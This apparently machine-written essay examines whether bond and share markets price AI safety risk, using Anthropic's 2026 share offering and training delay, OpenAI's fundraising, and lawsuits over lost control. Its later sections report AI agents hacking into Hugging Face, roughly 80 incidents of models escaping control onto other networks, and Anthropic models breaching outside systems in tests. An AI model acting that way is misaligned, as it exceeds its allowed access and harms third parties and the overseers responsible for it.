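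| Unequal gains | AI enriches shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less | Bond yields alone can't confirm it |
| A savings glut | AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of the gain | The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares moved little around the releases |
| Safer government debt | Faster growth improves the US government's finances | The cost of insuring against a US default hardly changed |

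For lower perceived extinction risk to explain the result, investors must have started with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, because a probability can't fall below zero. That comes to about 26% over ten years. Some AI researchers give estimates that high, but it is hard to believe that the typical bond investor did in 2022 and then became less worried with every new model. The figure also includes the chance of unlimited abundance, which has the same effect on saving, but this hardly makes it more believable. Lower expected growth is little better as an explanation, since the required drop of 1.5 percentage points is most of the roughly 2% a year by which American living standards have grown over the long run. Andrews and Farboodi accept that their estimates seem surprisingly large and that their model rests on implausible assumptions.

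The result also depends on which models are included. Nearly all of the 30 releases were closed models, which people can use only through the lab or its partners. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open ones. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around the open ones. Across all the models, the effect was close to zero. In this sample, it also made no clear difference whether forecasters then expected general AI sooner or later.

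Yields rose around the releases of open models, and Björkegren mentions two possible explanations that he can't tell apart. Investors may have worried about misuse, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The rise could also reflect expected borrowing, because open models let more companies build their own AI products and those companies may need loans. He also warns that the release dates may have coincided with other market news.

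Both papers are about new models, so they don't test how bond markets respond to safety findings. A finding published on its own would make a cleaner test, because it could raise fears without raising hopes of a better product. If yields rose after a series of such findings, extinction risk would be one of the more natural explanations. If they didn't, investors might have been unworried, or they might have expected regulators to slow AI and growth, which would offset the effect of their fear on yields.

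### Why extinction risk may leave no trace in share prices

Comparing companies' share prices is a poor way to detect investors' fear of extinction, because no investment pays out after everyone is dead. Suppose a frontier lab's shares will be worth $200 next year and a supermarket's will be worth $100, and ignore interest. Investors then learn of a 10% chance that the lab's next model will kill everyone within the year. Both companies' shares would be worthless if that happened, so the lab's fall to $180 and the supermarket's to $90. The lab's shares are still worth twice as much as the supermarket's, even though the lab caused the danger.

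An event study would miss this. If every share falls 10%, a share with a b of 1 has an abnormal return of zero. Suppose the shares of a lab that might cause the catastrophe usually move 1.3 times as much as the market. The formula predicts a 13% fall, so the study records the actual 10% fall as an abnormal gain of 3%.

Andrews and Farboodi use the same principle. If only a change in the chance of extinction had moved bond yields, ordinary government bonds and inflation-linked ones due on the same date would have kept the same relative price. Their relative price changed, at least for bonds with many years to run, so something else must have contributed to the fall in yields.

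Traders also have little reason to correct a price that ignores extinction. A hedge fund that expects new regulation can bet against a lab's shares and profit when the regulation arrives. Suppose instead that the fund is sure the chance of extinction is 10%, while everyone else thinks it is zero and pays $200 for the lab's shares. The fund can borrow shares and sell them for $200. If humanity survives, the fund has to buy them back for $200 and gains nothing. If humanity dies out, the fund never has to repay, but nobody is left to use the money. The fund profits only if other investors become frightened before then and the price drops. Otherwise, its only advantage is that it can spend the $200 before extinction, and a pension fund saving for people who will retire in 2060 has little use for that.

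Prices should be more informative about disasters that the financial system would survive. An accident that ruined some companies and spared others would change their relative values, so investors who had foreseen it could profit. Even so, the effect on prices would be hard to see before the accident. In the earlier example, a lab skipped a safeguard and added a 1% chance of an accident that would destroy $20 trillion of share value. The expected loss is $200 billion, or about 0.13% of the value of all the world's listed shares if they are worth $150 trillion. The market moves by more than that on most days.

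## Whether money follows safety decisions at the labs

Outsiders can see some of investors' decisions about whether to give a lab new money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Eleven days after trading began, it announced that it had postponed training its next model for safety reasons. OpenAI continued to raise money privately after the July incidents.

A single case of a lab's shares rising when it slows down would be enough to disprove the claim that investors always punish delays. But a few episodes like these can't show how investors usually respond, and nobody can rerun Anthropic's offering without the warnings to see what the shares would have sold for.

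### The largest share offering on record

Anthropic's chief executive had warned buyers well in advance. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that companies had to slow down so safety work could keep up. Anthropic's prospectus repeated his warning of existential risk at length, and PBS News put it in the headline of *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) when the company filed.

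Investors still bought the shares, and the main offering raised a record $81 billion at $83 each. The banks that ran it also used their option to sell up to 147 million more shares, worth about $12.2 billion. This took the public offering to $93.5 billion, and a private sale added $26 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). The total of $119.5 billion includes shares that Anthropic's co-founders sold.

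On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares rose by as much as 39% and closed 17% above the offering price. Investors who had bought the $93.5 billion of shares in the offering had a paper gain of about $16 billion. The 17% rise was close to the average first-day rise for American offerings since 1980, which Jay Ritter puts at about 19%. It therefore does not suggest that the warnings frightened buyers or that buyers were exceptionally enthusiastic.

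Outsiders also cannot tell from a successful offering how many investors refused to buy. Suppose funds wanted $200 billion of the shares at $83, and safety concerns eliminated a quarter of that demand. Orders would still have totaled $150 billion for $93.5 billion of shares. Anthropic might have had to accept a slightly lower price, but the shares would still have sold out.

### The statement against Anthropic

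The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while racing to build AI that improves itself. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

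*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's three charges against Anthropic. The first is that the company warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping promises to pause unilaterally, and the third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge matters most to shareholders. It has some support in the prospectus, where Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals unless it could use AI to improve its AI.

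The signatories disagree about most other things. They include safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, who has argued that companies should serve their shareholders' wider welfare and not just the share price. Some have competing interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. The published names include two venture investors, Geoff Ralston of the Safe AI Fund and Joseph Jacks of OSS Capital, but no pension fund or large asset manager.

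The first day's trading doesn't show that investors weighed the statement and rejected it. Institutions usually place their orders before the final price is set, so most had probably committed by the time the statement appeared. The main charges were also already public. Axios had reported in July that four labs, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. And the signatories didn't ask anyone not to buy the shares. SOC Investment Group's letters to the underwriter and prospective investors were a better test. They asked for a delay and for caution while there was still time, but the offering went ahead.

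### The fall on the second day

Anthropic's shares fell by more than 10% before the market opened on Friday 20 November. Shares were falling around the world, so the statement against the company may not have caused the drop, though someone who had read it might have thought it did.

| Share or index, 20 November | Fall |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | 14.5% |
| Anthropic, before the market opened | More than 10% |
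| Taiwan's stock market | 6.7% |
| TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips | About 6% |
| MSCI Asia Pacific index | 3.3% |
| Nasdaq 100 futures | 1.8% |

Hof (2026) and Dina point to factors other than safety findings. In *Anthropic goes public*, Hof blamed worries about AI spending and a likely rise in interest rates. Dina cites Bloomberg's reporting on concerns about Nvidia after its chief executive's removal, and on the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, which could make new data centres harder to approve.

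If Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq 100, the market would account for about 3.6 points of the fall, leaving more than six unexplained. Bloomberg pointed to Apple's plans for its own AI agent, which would compete with Anthropic's products, and some buyers may have been taking profits. Safety worries could have contributed, but nothing in the timing or the coverage suggests they did.

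The market is also an imperfect benchmark, because the offering may have helped push it down. Hof thought Anthropic's debut lowered other AI shares somewhat. Investors had to find $93.5 billion, and some probably sold Nvidia or Microsoft shares to raise it.

### What Anthropic delayed

On Monday 30 November, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that labs had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

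The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the start moved from November to January and that customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models. Amodei wanted the extra weeks to work on alignment and to make the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, harder to steal. Anyone who stole them could run the model. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

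Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

The six-week postponement is more than Anthropic had led investors to expect. Weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. But the delay is short, and it costs no revenue straight away. Holding back a finished model that customers were waiting for would test the company and its shareholders more. The training run was also due to start in the same month that Anthropic sold its shares, so a buyer could reasonably ask when the company decided to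 postpone it.

### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher after the announcement. Nolan published that figure about an hour later, so it covers only the first trades. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 7% is about $105 billion.

It is hard to explain the whole 7% rise as a reward for caution. If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, the company would lose about 1.3% of its value at the 12% discount rate that PitchBook used, and more if customers moved to faster rivals. For the shares to end up 7% higher, the benefits of the delay would have to be worth over 8%. If the only benefit were a smaller chance of an accident that destroyed the company, the delay would have to reduce that chance by about eight percentage points. Investors were rushing to buy the shares eleven days earlier, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought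 the risk was that large.

Caution could also benefit the company in more ordinary ways, by reassuring business customers, winning goodwill from regulators or making a lawsuit less likely. These benefits are more believable, but 8% of the company's value is still a lot to expect from six weeks of caution.

The announcement may instead have persuaded investors that the next model would be very powerful. A lab is more likely to worry about security when its model is worth stealing, and a company that is willing to wait may be confident it is ahead. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On 1 December the company confirmed a result against one type of encryption but said it had no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. If the rumours caused the rise,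 this more modest account should have reversed part of it. Comparing prices just before and after the statement would help test this.

Coincidence is also a serious possibility. The shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to establish how much they normally move. Fortune reported in December that they fell below $83 within a week of listing but had risen about 45% from that level, to around $120, by 4 December. If the standard deviation of their daily moves is 5 percentage points, a move of at least 7% in either direction will occur on about one day in six. AI shares may also have been recovering that morning from their November fall. A researcher could check this by comparing Anthropic with Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia over the same hours.

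The rise in the shares is even harder to interpret because prices respond to surprises, and investors already knew from the September essay that Amodei wanted to slow down. Some may have feared a much longer delay and been relieved that the pause was six weeks, even though Anthropic said it might extend it. In that case the shares would have risen because the company was less cautious than investors had expected.

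The episode is good evidence that a delay for safety doesn't always hurt a lab's shares, but weak evidence that investors pay for safety, because several of the other explanations would produce the same rise. Shareholders didn't cause the delay either, since the founders control most votes and could have delayed whatever shareholders thought. The offering probably did help, because a company that has just raised more than $100 billion can more easily afford to wait.

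### OpenAI's fundraising after July

OpenAI had the most widely reported safety failure of the year but did not obviously lose access to capital. It had postponed its listing, citing safety, and was still raising money privately on 1 December. If private investors had all turned it away, it would have had a strong reason to list sooner.

OpenAI's stated reason for waiting may be sincere, but postponing a listing doesn't by itself slow research. The delay also let OpenAI put off publishing a prospectus, in which it would have had to describe the July incidents under the threat of lawsuits.

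A funding round that closed in March 2026 valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The price of its next round will be weak evidence of how investors judged the July break-in, because a higher price could reflect growing revenue and a lower one could reflect November's fall in AI shares. The terms would be better evidence. If new investors demanded prompt reports of any incident, or a right to withhold money after one, they would clearly have learned something from the break-in. Such contracts are usually private, though.

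Hugging Face found a buyer within about two months of OpenAI's agents breaking into it. Nvidia bought the company in September for roughly $13 billion, according to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), which quotes CNBC. Investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023. AI companies in general became much more valuable over those three years, so the break-in may still have lowered the price, but it didn't stop Nvidia from buying the company.

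### Capital with safety conditions

A fund that objects to a company's conduct can refuse to own its shares. Many funds exclude makers of tobacco or certain weapons, and they could treat a frontier lab the same way. But the labs' owners and partners are among the largest companies in the world. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended ethical exclusions from its sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers feared that the rules could force the fund to sell companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their business with Israel. An exclusion over AI safety would create the same problem, because a fund that sold all three would no longer track the market it was meant to follow.

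Lenders and credit-rating agencies want to know whether a borrower will repay. When Moody's commented in September 2025 on Oracle's enormous contracts to supply computing power, it was concerned that Oracle would depend on payments from a small number of AI companies. A safety failure at one of those companies matters to Oracle's lenders if it stops the company from paying, which an incident that embarrasses it for a month probably won't do.

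Lenders have attached other conditions to loans before. In 2017 a group of banks lent Philips, the Dutch electronics and health company, €1 billion at an interest rate that depended partly on its sustainability rating. A loan to a lab could work similarly, with a lower rate if an outside evaluator confirmed that the lab had completed its promised tests. The loan would need an evaluator that the lab couldn't choose or dismiss, and an interest saving large enough to compete with the profit from releasing a model early. Insurers have so far been more inclined to exclude AI claims than to set safety conditions for covering them.

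Some investors fund safety directly, though on a much smaller scale. Ralston's Safe AI Fund launched in 2025 with plans to invest $100,000 at a time in startups that make AI safer. Larger sums have gone to a few companies that describe safety as their business.

| Company | What it does | Amount raised | Compared with Anthropic's $119.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Aims to build safe superintelligence | About $3 billion by April 2025 | 2.5% |
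| Goodfire | Studies how models work internally | $150 million in February 2026 | 0.13% |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Sets standards for AI agents, audits them and insures them | $15 million in July 2025 | 0.01% |

These three are examples, not a full count of the sector. Safe Superintelligence is a lab trying to build the technology that others want to slow down, so the investors behind its $3 billion are trusting one team's intentions. Goodfire and the insurer could make frontier models safer if the labs or their customers bought what they sell, but neither can require Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything. Investors who supplied 1% of Anthropic's $119.5 billion would have had about $1.2 billion to attach conditions to, over seven times what Goodfire and the insurer raised together. Investors can attach such conditions in private rounds and loans, but not in a public offering,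 where every buyer gets the same shares on the same terms. OpenAI is still raising money privately.

### Lawsuits over loss of control

Lawsuits can make a safety failure cost a lab money even if investors pay no attention to safety. In September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argued that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit.

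California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a more threatening suit on 16 November. According to Farrell (2026), in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*, the 31-page complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it. Bonta wants the court to change how OpenAI works and impose financial penalties. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had been singled out for problems other major AI firms had faced, and that it had investigated the incident openly.

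Investors have already learned something new from the suit. According to Slashdot, Bonta said OpenAI had told his investigators about 80 incidents in which it lost control of its models and they reached other organisations' networks and websites. He added that the company hadn't provided the details his office needed to evaluate them. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether most of the incidents were trivial or some were as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. An investor considering OpenAI's private round can now ask the company for them.

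The possible penalty is very hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the two grounds for the suit, allows up to $2,500 for each violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it decided that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them. In an earlier case under California's consumer laws, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a sum equal to about 0.04% of OpenAI's March valuation.

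The suit's other ground is public nuisance, which lets a court order a company to remove a danger to the public. In California, a public nuisance suit over lead paint lasted almost two decades before the paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. A case against OpenAI could also take years, and investors who expect to sell their shares before it ends have little reason to value them much lower today.

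An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than a fine. If a court barred OpenAI from testing agents' hacking skills until an outsider had approved the safeguards, and this delayed a major release by a quarter, the company could lose billions in revenue and some customers for good. Investors buying Anthropic's shares also had reason to follow the case, since Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests too. Bonta filed his suit three days before those shares began trading, with no visible effect on the offering.

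In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". If courts agree, the cost of harms that used to fall on outsiders will start to appear in the labs' accounts, and ordinary investors will have a financial reason to ask about them. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave this kind of liability intact, so that a lab that fails to take reasonable care pays for the harm it causes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability is vital but doesn't think it gives labs strong enough incentives on its own.
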